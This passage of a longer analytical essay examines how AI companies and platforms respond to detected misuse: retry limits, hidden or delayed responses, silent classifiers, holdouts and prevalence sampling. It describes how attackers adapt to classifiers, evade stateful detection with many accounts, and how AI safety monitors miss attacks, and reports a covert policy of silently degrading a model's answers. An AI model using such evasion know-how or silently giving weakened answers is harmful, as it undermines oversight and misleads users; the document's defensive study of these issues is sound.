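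Heavier disguise generally made the sentences harder to detect and harder to understand. With one kind of disguise, an older small model missed half of the misinformation once about 2.7 words per sentence had changed, but it recovered fewer than half of the disguised words after only about one change. Two other kinds stayed readable throughout, and the model still caught most of those sentences. On this evidence, a spammer who wants to reach the general public loses much of the audience by disguising the text enough to avoid the filter.

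However, the readers in this experiment were language models, and Fillies and colleagues expect people who share a background to understand heavier disguises. That fits the Instagram groups, whose members only had to understand each other. Disguise may hinder someone asking an AI model for help even less, because the request has only one reader. That attacker mainly loses time, and perhaps some quality in the answer.

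### Probing leaves traces

The 9,000 queries in Lowd and Meek's experiment would be easy to notice if they came from one account. If half of them were blocked and the company closed each account after three blocks, the attacker would need 1,500 accounts. Several defences check for such patterns across requests instead of evaluating each request alone.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes one such defence, called AdvGuard. It protects the hidden instructions a company gives its model from people who try to extract them through a series of questions. AdvGuard scores each question and tracks how the questions in a session relate to one another. Once a session has enough questions to analyse, AdvGuard can respond to a suspicious pattern by refusing everything that follows in that session. The natural measure of success is how many questions an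 attacker can ask before this happens, because even a very accurate detector is of little use if it needs ten questions to detect an attack that takes only five.

Older defences for other classifiers have similar limits. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) describes two. One flags accounts that send many queries close to the classifier's boundary, but an attacker can avoid it by using several accounts. Another compares each query with everyone's past queries, which can produce false alarms when harmless inputs resemble each other, as successive stills from a security camera do. A programmer who keeps rephrasing a question because the model misunderstood it could also cause a false alarm. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) finds that keeping a user's most suspicious requests on record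 improves detection of AI misuse, though a user who adapts can weaken this defence.

Disguised wording can be a sign of an attack, but it is not a reliable one. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), a study of coded language on TikTok and Bluesky, warns that vulnerable people also use such language to protect themselves.

Limiting retries is simpler than any of this and may achieve more than hiding the result. In the retry table, an attacker who learns from each block gets through 97% of the time within ten tries but only 27% within three. Most of the benefit of learning comes in later tries, which a limit of three would prevent.

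If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, a user who sends 300 of them will be blocked three times on average. Closing accounts after three blocks would therefore eventually close nearly every harmless user's account. A company could instead count only recent blocks, or only those above a stricter threshold. If that threshold had a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a harmless user would have to send about 30,000 messages, on average, to reach three blocks.

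A platform could also respond with something milder than closing the account. Kaushik and Hasan found that a small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages on Roblox. They suggest using a slower but better classifier, possibly with human moderators, for users with many blocks. This would be too expensive to use for everyone.

### Does it help to keep the rules secret?

Revealing little about a classifier may make it harder to attack, but that protection can end suddenly. Once one attacker finds a request that gets through and posts it online, everyone else can succeed on the first try, so limiting retries no longer helps. Fable 5 had been public for three days when a single technique from researchers at Amazon led to its suspension.

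A company's exposure depends partly on where its classifier runs. Bursztein describes underground services that test malicious files against every antivirus product, so criminals can finish experimenting before they attack anyone. An AI company that keeps its classifier on its own servers can at least see the attempts, unless an attacker can build a good imitation of it to practise on.

Economists and computer scientists have studied a related problem, called strategic classification, in which people change what they present to get a better result. Much of this work finds that secrecy can hurt the organisation that relies on it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a lender that sets its rule expecting applicants to adjust their finances to meet it. If the rule is secret, applicants have to guess it from what happened to other people. Ghalme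 and colleagues define the "price of opacity" as the lender's error rate when applicants guess the rule minus its error rate when they know it.

Using about 20,000 real loan applications and simulated responses from applicants, Ghalme and colleagues found that keeping the lender's rule secret raised its error rate by about nine percentage points when applicants had seen only a few earlier decisions, and by about four points when they had seen thousands. The lender had set a high bar, assuming that creditworthy applicants would do what was needed to clear it, but many misjudged what was needed and fell short. They also found cases where secrecy reduced errors.

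Hiding a classifier can do more harm when people face it repeatedly. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies applicants who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. Hiding the rule can multiply the decision-maker's worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how slowly the applicants forget old rules. If *γ* is 0.9, that is a factor of ten.

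Other work favours partial disclosure. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that releasing some information can improve accuracy, because it may be enough to help qualified people pass but not unqualified people. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) conclude that the best policy generally lies between full disclosure and complete secrecy. They give the example of a firm that announces two possible topics for a coding interview and then tests only one. Applicants who know both topics don't need to worry about which one is tested, but those who know only one can't be sure of passing.

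These results don't transfer easily to the misuse of AI. In the loan model, secrecy does harm because it confuses creditworthy applicants, whom the lender wants to approve. Someone looking for help with ransomware has no legitimate way to qualify, so confusing them does the company no harm. Hikri and Rosenfeld also assume that people are cautious and make an effort only if it would be worthwhile under every possible rule. An attacker who can retry without penalty has no need for caution, because a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds. Limiting retries would make each wrong guess a bigger setback, and so make secrecy more effective.

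The closest counterpart to the creditworthy applicant is the harmless user whose request falls near the boundary, such as a biologist or a security analyst. Knowing the rule could save this user a lot of wasted effort. Anthropic partly provides this by publishing the categories of cybersecurity work it means to block, without revealing which wording will get through. An attacker could have worked out most of those categories from a handful of blocks.

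## Can the response be hidden or delayed, and is that fair?

Besides visibly blocking an attack or silently flagging it, a company can act on a detection and hide its response, or delay the response until the attacker can no longer tell what caused it. Hiding the response can prevent the harm at once if the company can make a failed attack look successful. Delaying it is easier, but the attack usually continues in the meantime.

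### Facebook's four phases

In 2011, Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described the software that Facebook then used against spam, fake accounts and phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords). It ran 25 billion checks a day on what users read and posted. The paper presents the contest with attackers as a cycle of four phases:

| Phase | What is happening | Who controls it |
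|---|---|---|
| Attack | Facebook hasn't noticed the attack yet | Attacker |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed, but is still preparing a response, for example by training a classifier | Attacker |
| Defense | The attack has stopped working, but the attacker doesn't know | Defender |
| Mutate | The attacker has found out and is changing the attack | Defender |

Then the cycle starts again. The attacker makes money in the first two phases and mostly loses it in the last two, so Facebook tried to shorten the first two and lengthen the last two until the attack was no longer profitable.

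Facebook lengthened the Defense phase by hiding its response. When it suspected an account of phishing, it hid the phishing messages from everyone except the account's owner, so a phisher who checked the sent messages would find nothing wrong. A phisher can discover this by sending a test message to a second account, and one who counts stolen passwords will eventually notice that no more are coming in. Stein and colleagues don't measure how much time hiding the messages gained.

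Facebook tried to lengthen the Mutate phase by relying on features that are hard for attackers to change. Early phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines, and when Facebook filtered these, the phishers broke up the text with punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook then turned to users' spam reports and to the internet addresses the messages came from. Attackers then had to send their messages through botnets (networks of hijacked computers), which cost far more than rewording a subject line. This approach works even if the attacker knows exactly what Facebook is doing.

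Speed could matter more than accuracy. According to Stein and colleagues, a 2% false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. If those rates apply to the affected users, the earlier classifier wrongly catches 20 people and the later one 1,000, after the attack has reached another 99,000 people. Facebook took until the eighth hour to detect one phishing attack that they plot, while the phishers used each stolen account to steal more. Waiting a few more days to confuse the phishers would have been a disaster, so Facebook responded as fast as it could and hid the response instead.

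Facebook's classifiers produced scores, and a separate "policy engine" chose the response by applying rules that analysts had written. Under one example rule, a private message that contains a link goes to the recipient's spam folder if one classifier's score for fake accounts is above 0.41 and another's score for bad links is above 0.74. Other rules could block an action, ask for proof of identity or disable an account. The policy engine could also exempt a few users so that Facebook could check its classifiers. Stein and colleagues argue that business and policy considerations don't belong inside a trained classifier and would only make it less accurate. This design let Facebook switch from a visible response to a hidden one by changing a rule, without building another classifier.

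In the talk *Protecting the Graph*, Stein (2011) listed more responses, including CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop automated programs) and password resets. He also described a way to respond late and still prevent some harm. Facebook routed links through its own servers, so if it found that a link was malicious after the message had arrived, it could still warn people when they clicked.

Facebook used the term "creepers" for real users who bothered others, for instance by sending friend requests to strangers. Many of them didn't know they were causing a problem, and a hidden response would not have told them. Facebook instead taught them how to use the site properly. Stein and colleagues say this substantially improved behaviour, though they give no figures.

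### Delayed bans in online games

The best-known delayed response comes from Valve, the company behind the Steam game store and *Counter-Strike*. Its Valve Anti-Cheat system, or VAC, looks for cheating software on players' computers. According to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*, a page on Valve's site that its community can edit, VAC flags a cheater's account immediately but usually waits a few days to a week to tell the player, because Valve wants to catch as many cheaters as possible.

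Valve's help pages don't mention the delay, but they confirm that the company keeps its methods secret. In *I've been VAC banned*, Valve refuses to tell players which program it detected because this "would only benefit cheat developers".

Delaying bans slows down cheat developers' experiments. A developer who is banned within a minute can try dozens of versions in an afternoon and find out which change avoids detection. If the ban takes a week, each account can test only one version a week, though the developer can buy more accounts, as they can to get around limits on retries. The delay also gives more customers time to install a cheat that VAC can already detect.

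Delaying a ban harms other players. A cheater who plays five ten-player matches a day can spoil 35 matches in a week, each for nine other people. Valve doesn't always wait. In *Counter-Strike 2*, a component called VAC Live automatically cancels a match when it detects a cheater.

No published data show whether delayed bans reduce cheating. Digital Trends' *Valve cracks down on cheaters, bans a record 40,000* reports 40,411 bans in one day in July 2017, up from the previous record of 15,227. But the number could have risen because Valve caught a larger share of cheaters, more people cheated, or Valve had been saving up detections.

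### Declines that don't give the real reason

Payment companies often say that a card was refused but not why. This is partly to frustrate card testing, in which a fraudster tries stolen card numbers to find out which ones still work. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing* explains that fraudsters use scripts to try many cards, by making small payments or saving the cards to an account, and collect the banks' responses.

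Stripe, which processes payments for online shops, tells shops not to reveal to customers why a payment was declined if the card has been reported lost or stolen, if Stripe suspects fraud, or if the payment matches the shop's own block list. The customer should see the same message as when the reason is unknown. The shop still receives the specific decline code, so it can keep a detailed record without showing it to a possible thief.

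A vague decline message mainly hides suspicion of fraud. Someone testing stolen cards can't tell whether the owner has reported the theft or Stripe's fraud detection has detected a pattern. However vague the declines are, an approved payment still shows that a card works. Stripe also has separate codes for an expired card and an incorrect security code, and when the security code is wrong, it advises having the customer try again with the correct one.

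An honest customer can't tell why a payment was declined either. The usual advice after a generic decline is to contact the bank that issued the card, but if Stripe stopped the payment, the bank may not know why.

Delay can help here too. Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023) recommends random pauses when a website checks an account. A pause averaging five seconds would barely delay an honest customer, but it would add about 14 hours for a script that checks 10,000 cards one after another. An attacker could avoid much of the delay by running many copies of the script at once, which is presumably one reason Visa also recommends limiting how many transactions a shop accepts in a given time. Neither Visa nor Stripe gives figures on how much pauses or vague messages reduce card testing.

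Shops, at least, need to know why a bank declined a payment. In 2021, the payment processor Elavon told its customers that many of the generic codes banks send do little to help a shop decide whether to retry a payment, and that their use should remain minimal. Visa now discourages banks from using these codes and, according to TabaPay's *Visa Response Code Updates*, counts them when it calculates a fee. This is compatible with Stripe's advice because a bank can tell the shop the reason without the shop telling the customer.

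### The right to a reason

People can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and the company also loses a way to discover its mistakes. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1,000 people and 5% of them complain, the company gets 50 complaints that could reveal the problem. If it hides the blocks, it may get none, and a fault that affects everyone who uses a certain phrase could last for months.

VAC hides part of its response. Players eventually learn that they have a ban, and Valve advises other game developers to explain clearly to banned players why they can't play. But a player can't find out which program caused a VAC ban and can't appeal. Valve says it automatically removes bans that it finds were incorrect. It once banned more than 12,000 players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* because Steam had updated a game file at the wrong moment, then reversed the bans and gave each player a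 free game. An error on that scale is hard to miss, but a single player wrongly banned over an unusual program has to hope that Valve investigates without hearing their side.

The European Union has made some hidden responses illegal. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires services that host users' content to give reasons when they restrict it. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers removing or demoting content, cutting off payments, and suspending or closing accounts. If the service has the user's electronic contact details, the duty applies no later than the date of the restriction. The law's preamble, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 55*, mentions "shadow banning", which means limiting who can see a user's posts or blocking the user from a community without their knowledge.

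On this wording, a platform can probably delay its response but can't hide it. If it detects a violation on Monday and restricts the account a week later, it owes the user an explanation when it restricts the account. If it secretly hides the user's posts on the day it detects the violation, it owes the explanation that day.

There is an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which the preamble describes as content that people spread by deliberately manipulating the service, for instance with bots or fake accounts. A mass spam campaign clearly fits, so a platform could still hide its response to one. An attack on one person fits less well. Facebook's engineers mention phishers who targeted individual poker players to steal their chips, which is deceptive but hardly high-volume.

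The exception also has to rely on the platform's own judgement. If a classifier mistakes a small business for a spam network, the business won't get an explanation, even though it needs one more than most users do. A platform could reduce this problem by having a person check a sample of the accounts it treats as exempt.

Courts have begun to apply the duty. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that a court in Amsterdam ruled against X, formerly Twitter, for restricting a user's visibility without "a clear and specific statement of reasons". *Shadowbanned on X* (van de Kerkhof, Goanta and colleagues, 2025) notes that the case began as a small claim, so a user doesn't need a large lawsuit to enforce the duty. A court in Ghent ruled against Meta under a different law, the EU's data protection regulation, because Meta had not told a user about its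 automated decision-making or the logic behind it.

*Beyond Removal* (2025) describes demotion as an attempt to balance free speech and safety, since the post stays up but fewer people see it. Critics object to the power this gives platforms and suspect them of bias. When demotion is secret, those suspicions are hard to settle, because a user whose posts suddenly get fewer views can't easily tell whether the platform has demoted them or people have lost interest. Telling users would keep the advantage of a milder restriction, but manipulators would also learn when to change tactics.

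### Sending flagged requests to a weaker model

Facebook could hide a phishing message from the victim without alerting the sender, because they were different people. Someone who asks an AI model for malware receives the answer themselves, so a company can hide its intervention only by giving a worse answer and letting the user think it is the model's best.

Anthropic briefly used a hidden response with Fable 5. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model openly passed risky cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model. But a paragraph in its 319-page system card, which describes its safety testing, revealed a different policy for advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling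 the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

AI researchers were furious about the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote in a post quoted by WinBuzzer (2026) that it "could silently damage all sorts of work". Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and said that these requests would also switch visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

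The hidden version probably harmed honest users most. A researcher who received deliberately weak code might spend days looking for the fault in their own design, or publish a test that understated what Fable 5 could do. Someone trying to get around the restriction would know to suspect the answer and could compare it with another model's. Hiding the response still had some value. WinBuzzer reports that Anthropic warned that visible safeguards may be easier to get around.

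By October 2026, Anthropic was telling users whenever its classifiers switched their conversation to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice and a label showing which model answered. Biology requests usually go to Opus 5 and offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never wrote can cause a switch. Without a notice, the user would be unlikely to work that out. Anthropic also asks users to report wrong blocks and uses the reports to narrow the safeguards, which works only if users know about the blocks.

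Switching models can be better than refusing because a harmless user loses less. The earlier calculation assigned a loss of 1 to a wrong refusal and 99 to an unsafe answer. Suppose that a harmless user loses only 0.2 by getting the older model's answer, and that an unsafe request causes irreversible harm of 9 if the older model handles it. Switching then has the lowest expected loss when the chance that the request is unsafe is between about 0.2% and 8%. The newer model should answer when the chance is lower, and refusing is better when it is higher. One classifier could again choose between these responses using two thresholds.

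These numbers are based on the assumption that the older model's answer is useful, but some users would rather have a plain refusal. Someone comparing models doesn't want Opus answers among the Fable results, even with labels. A programmer may prefer to reword the request, especially since the conversation stays on Opus after a switch until the user changes it back. Anthropic lets users turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. Customers who build software on Anthropic's models get refusals by default and have to set up switching themselves. This default seems sensible, because a program might never read the notice.

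A visible switch gives an attacker the same information as a visible block, so Anthropic has also made some retries more expensive by charging for certain requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It applies only to biology, AI development and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model), where Anthropic says its false-positive rates are lowest. A biologist who asks a harmless question can still be charged for a refusal.

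## Why is a detector harder to measure once it blocks?

Suppose an AI company receives 100,000 requests in a month, 1,000 of them harmful, and its classifier blocks 800 of the harmful ones. The next month it receives the same number of requests, but the classifier blocks only 400. If every blocked request was harmful, attackers may have given up, or they may have learned to get past the classifier.

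| | Month one | Month two, if attackers gave up | Month two, if attackers adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Blocked | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Missed | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 80% | 40% |

The number of harmful requests that get through has either halved or tripled, and the count of blocks is 400 in both cases.

To find out which it is, the company can take a random sample of the requests that passed and have people label them. In month two 99,600 requests passed, so a sample of 10,000 should contain about 10 harmful requests if attackers gave up and about 60 if they adapted. The first number would rarely exceed 17 by chance, and the second would rarely fall below 45. A sample of 1,000 would be much less reliable, because the expected numbers would be about one and six.

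Labelling 10,000 requests would again take reviewers more than 800 hours, and nearly all of those requests would be harmless. Counting blocks takes almost no work, so it is tempting to rely on that count instead.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Courts have a similar problem with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. Anyone testing whether an algorithm would decide better than judges therefore has outcomes only for the defendants judges released, who are not a random sample. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the "selective labels" problem.

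When a strict judge jails the kind of defendant whom a lenient judge releases, the lenient judge's cases give some idea of what the jailed defendants would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the method from Lakkaraju and colleagues relies on such disagreement between judges. A classifier with a fixed threshold doesn't produce this disagreement, because it blocks every request that scores above the threshold and lets no comparable request through.

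The problem is milder for blocked prompts, because most of the evidence is in the text. A reviewer can read a request for ransomware and label it harmful even though nobody answered it. Meta checks its moderation this way by labelling samples of the content it has acted against, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to settle disagreements. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of its actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026.

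Those figures mean that 8–9% of Meta's actions were mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in one quarter of 2025. Both can be true because Meta removes only a small share of all posts. Labelling a sample of blocks shows what share were correct, but it can't give the catch rate because the sample leaves out whatever the classifier missed.

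If the classifier stops an answer before the model writes it, reviewers have only the prompt to judge. They can often tell what the user wanted, but not whether the model would have provided it. The model might have refused or got the answer wrong. Blocking an agent loses even more evidence. In the phishing session that Pramod and colleagues describe, a block at message 25 would have left a record of the agent's decision to send the email, but not of whether it would have mailed out stolen passwords at message 68.

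Unlike a court, an AI company can generate the blocked answer privately and label it without sending it to anyone. This won't reveal what the user would have asked next, and for an agent, the company would need a realistic copy of the systems the agent was working on. The company may also not want its staff to produce instructions for a biological weapon just to check a classifier.

For an AI company, the larger gap in measurement is usually in the requests that pass. When a fraudulent card payment goes through, the cardholder eventually notices and disputes it, so the payment company learns about many of its misses. People who use a model to make ransomware rarely report it to the AI company, so the company may know less about the harm it allowed than the harm it prevented unless it samples the requests that passed.

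### Predictions that change what they predict

Blocking can also change how much harm there is to detect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect their own outcomes. A bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Other predictions make the predicted outcome less likely. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which may lead drivers to avoid a road they expect to be jammed.

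Sometimes the purpose of a prediction is to change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors predict who might develop a medical condition in order to prevent it. If a model identifies 100 patients and treatment keeps 90 of them healthy, the records will make the model look wrong about those 90.

A classifier that drives attackers away can look worse for the same reason. Suppose the classifier in the two-month example also wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, or about 100 a month. In month one, 89% of its blocks are correct. If the company then closes the attackers' accounts and half of the harmful requests disappear, only 80% of the classifier's blocks are correct in month two, although it is as good as before.

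Machine learning usually assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with settings *θ*. They define the model's "performative risk" as

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*),

where *Z* is a case together with its outcome, ℓ is the penalty for predicting it badly, and E is the average. The settings *θ* appear twice because they affect both the predictions and the cases. If a company tests a new classifier on last month's requests, the cases come from *D*(old *θ*), so the test can't show how attackers will respond to the new one.

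Retraining on the latest data doesn't always solve this. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than 1/2, and 1 whenever it predicts less. If the model starts by predicting 1, the outcome is 0, so retraining makes it predict 0, and then the outcome is 1. The model alternates forever and is wrong every time. Its best prediction would be 1/2.

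Retraining provably settles down if small changes to the model change the data little enough and the penalty function is well behaved. Further retraining then leaves the model unchanged. But a different model might still do better on the cases that it would itself produce, so a classifier can pass every monthly check without being the best one available.

Perdomo and colleagues treat people's adaptation to a rule as a special case of performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also includes attacks on classifiers, but denies that the idea is just Goodhart's law (that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim for it). For measurement, it helps to separate adaptation from attackers leaving. If attackers leave, there are fewer harmful requests, but the classifier may catch the same share of those that remain. Rewording requests instead lowers the catch rate without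 changing the number of requests.

### What a silent classifier can measure

Suppose the company keeps its blocking classifier and adds a silent monitoring classifier. This removes some of the distortion.

| Source of distortion | What happens after adding a silent classifier |
|---|---|
| Nobody sees what a blocked request would have led to | The problem remains, because the first classifier still blocks the request |
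| Enforcement changes how many harmful requests arrive | The problem remains, but the silent classifier doesn't add to it |
| Attackers adapt | They adapt to the blocking classifier, which affects the silent one only if the two rely on similar signs |

The silent classifier can also score the requests that the first classifier let through. Suppose it catches half of the harmful ones and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In month two it will flag about 150 requests if attackers gave up and about 400 if they adapted. The company can see that difference within days, without waiting for reviewers to label 10,000 requests.

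This works only if the silent classifier's catch rate stays the same. If the attackers' new wording also fools the silent classifier, and it catches only 8% of the 600 missed requests, it will again flag about 150, and the company will wrongly conclude that attackers gave up. A third classifier could fail in the same way. To check the catch rate, the company still needs reliable labels for a random sample of passed requests, including those that every classifier scored as safe.

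### Letting some blocked payments through

Payment companies can get the missing outcomes by deliberately letting through a few payments they would normally block. In a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains how Stripe did this. He describes training a fraud model on payments from 2013 and using it to block every payment that scored above 50. A year later, a new model trained in the same way did much worse in tests. The first model had been blocking payments all year, so the second had to learn from data in which much of the obvious fraud was missing. Manapat says fraudsters do adapt, but that this didn't explain such a large drop.

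Stripe's first solution was a holdout, which means a small random share of cases exempted from enforcement. It let through 5% of the payments it would have blocked and waited to see whether cardholders disputed them, which can take two months. Since Stripe let through one in 20, each of these payments stands for 20 and gets a weight of 20 (1/0.05). Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented numbers for a million payments:

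| Score | Payments | Payments let through | Fraud among them | Weight | Estimated total fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 80,000 |

The estimated catch rate is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 4,000 out of 14,000, or 29%. The holdout also shows that about 80% of the blocks were correct. Stripe used the same weights when it trained the next model, to make up for the missing payments.

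Letting through a uniform 5% is wasteful, because a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and Stripe learns little from letting it through. Manapat therefore recommends letting through more payments just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores. Each payment that goes through gets a weight of one divided by its chance of going through. With these weights, Stripe can estimate what would have happened with a different threshold or a different model, without trying each one on real customers.

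Estimates become unstable, though, when the chance of letting a payment through is very small. If Stripe lets through one in 10,000 of the highest-scoring payments, each one let through gets a weight of 10,000. When Stripe first tracked its catch rate over a moving 90-day window, the estimate jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

If Stripe made a separate random choice for each attempt, a fraudster could keep retrying a card until a payment went through. Manapat proposes making one random choice for the whole checkout session, so that either every attempt goes through or none does. This also avoids counting ten attempts by the same person as ten independent pieces of evidence.

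The holdout in the table lets through 4,000 fraudulent payments, but also 1,000 honest ones that Stripe would have refused. In practice, the share of honest payments may be higher. Stripe's *How we built it* says that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent and that Stripe wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Out of a million payments, Stripe would therefore block about 1,000 wrongly and at most about 1,000 correctly. On these rough figures, at least half of the payments in a holdout would be honest.

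### Measuring what users still see

To measure the violations they missed, social platforms mostly sample what users see. Facebook (2019) calls the result "prevalence", meaning the share of all views that went to content that breaks its rules. It samples views instead of posts, so a post's chance of entering the sample is proportional to how many views it gets. Prevalence includes views of posts that Facebook never detected, detected too late or wrongly left up.

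YouTube has a similar measure, the violative view rate. According to YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, since 2018 its enforcement reports had included the number of videos it removed. The new rate shows how much violating content people still watched. To calculate it, YouTube sends a sample of viewed videos to reviewers. The figures below come from Google's *Transparency Report* and from Meta.

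| Share of views that broke the rules | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, everything except spam | 0.63–0.72% (end of 2017) | 0.08–0.09% (end of 2024) |
| Facebook, nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% (end of 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (spring 2026) |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% (end of 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (spring 2026) |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% (end of 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (spring 2026) |

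Something close to the two-month example happened at Meta in 2025. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta stopped looking proactively for all but the most serious violations, and then removed far fewer hateful posts. The prevalence of violent content and harassment rose slightly, which suggests that weaker enforcement explains at least part of the drop in removals. Someone who saw only the number of removals could have concluded that people were posting less hate. The prevalence figures aren't conclusive, because they cover different kinds of content from the hateful posts, and Meta attributed one of the rises to a spike in violations in March.

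Prevalence can also change even when the amount of harmful content stays the same. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* says stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised YouTube's rate in 2025. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of that year, and Meta attributed this to better training for the reviewers who label the samples.

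The later fall in nudity on Facebook is harder to interpret. Meta says it used large language models to close gaps in enforcement, but it had also announced in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. If it did so on schedule, enforcement and measurement changed at about the same time, and some of the apparent improvement could come from the change in measurement.

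### Who labels the sample?

Pinterest has used a language model to label samples of posts every day for over a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest keeps this labeling separate from enforcement. The model's labels never lead to action against a post or a user. Pinterest's enforcement classifiers help choose which posts to examine, but their scores aren't used as labels.

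A post's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score (plus a tiny constant, so that low-scoring posts still have a chance). The share of violating posts in the sample was 6 to 11 times as large with this method as with sampling by views alone. Pinterest then weights each selected post by one divided by its chance of selection, as Stripe does with payments. If the enforcement classifier gets worse, the estimate becomes noisier but not systematically too high or too low. In a simulation with severely degraded scores, the margin of error grew by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth.

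An AI company could use its blocking classifier in the same way to find missed requests with fewer labels, but it would have to avoid relying too heavily on the scores. When Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power in their simulation, the margin of error became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few violating posts with low scores had very large weights, much like Stripe's rare payments.

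The labeller has the same base-rate problem as any other classifier. If θ now stands for the true prevalence, *r* for the labeller's catch rate and *f* for its false-positive rate, the measured prevalence is

*m* = *rθ* + *f*(1 − *θ*).

If the true prevalence and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%, about half of the measured violations are false. A company that knows the classifier's recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* can correct the measured prevalence *m* by calculating the true prevalence *θ* = (*m* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). Pinterest estimates *r* and *f* by sending a random part of each sample to human reviewers.

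In month two of the example, a labeller with a catch rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mark about 19 of the 10,000 sampled requests as harmful if attackers had given up, and about 64 if they had adapted. The company could still tell these two cases apart. But if the labeller's false-positive rate had risen to 0.6% without anyone noticing, it would mark about 69 even if attackers had given up.

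A shared blind spot is worse, because it hides harm instead of exaggerating it. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that Meta is also bringing more advanced AI into enforcement. If one model both enforced the rules and labelled the sample used to measure prevalence, a violating post that it failed to recognise would stay up and be counted as harmless. Measured prevalence could look very low while people saw as much of that content as before. Random sampling doesn't reveal these misses unless the labels come from people or from a model that makes different mistakes.

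### When the company can't let anything through

A 5% holdout is tolerable for card fraud because the bank can refund the money. For biological weapons, the company would be answering one in 20 of the requests it most wants to stop. If 200 of the flagged requests were truly dangerous, it would give out ten dangerous answers on average to check its classifier, and no plausible improvement in measurement would justify that.

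The company can still read the blocked requests, and it can sample those that passed, since labelling them afterwards does no further harm. But random sampling can easily miss very rare events. If reviewers find nothing dangerous in a sample of 10,000, the true rate could still be as high as about 30 in every 100,000 requests. That rate would be acceptable for spam but not for help with a weapon. Sampling high-scoring requests more often would help find dangerous ones, except those the classifier scores as safe.

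Companies therefore also use staged tests, in which testers create harmful cases and count how many the classifier misses. The testers already know which cases are harmful, and they can run the tests without giving a real attacker anything. But if they use the same cases every month, they can't distinguish the two versions of month two, because an unchanged classifier would catch the same 80% of the old cases even if real attackers had switched to new wording.

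Testers have to keep creating new cases, and the result depends on how they create them. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, found that a retired OpenAI monitor missed up to 23% of attacks, but as few as 0.2% of successful attacks when the test cases were more basic (Faisal, 2026, *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*).

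To choose between those numbers, a company needs some idea of what real attacks look like, and it knows least about the attacks that got past the classifier. It can base new test cases on any misses it finds in its labelled samples. For catastrophic misuse it may find hardly any, so it has to rely on its testers being at least as inventive as the attackers.

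## What happens when a model is trained against its detector?

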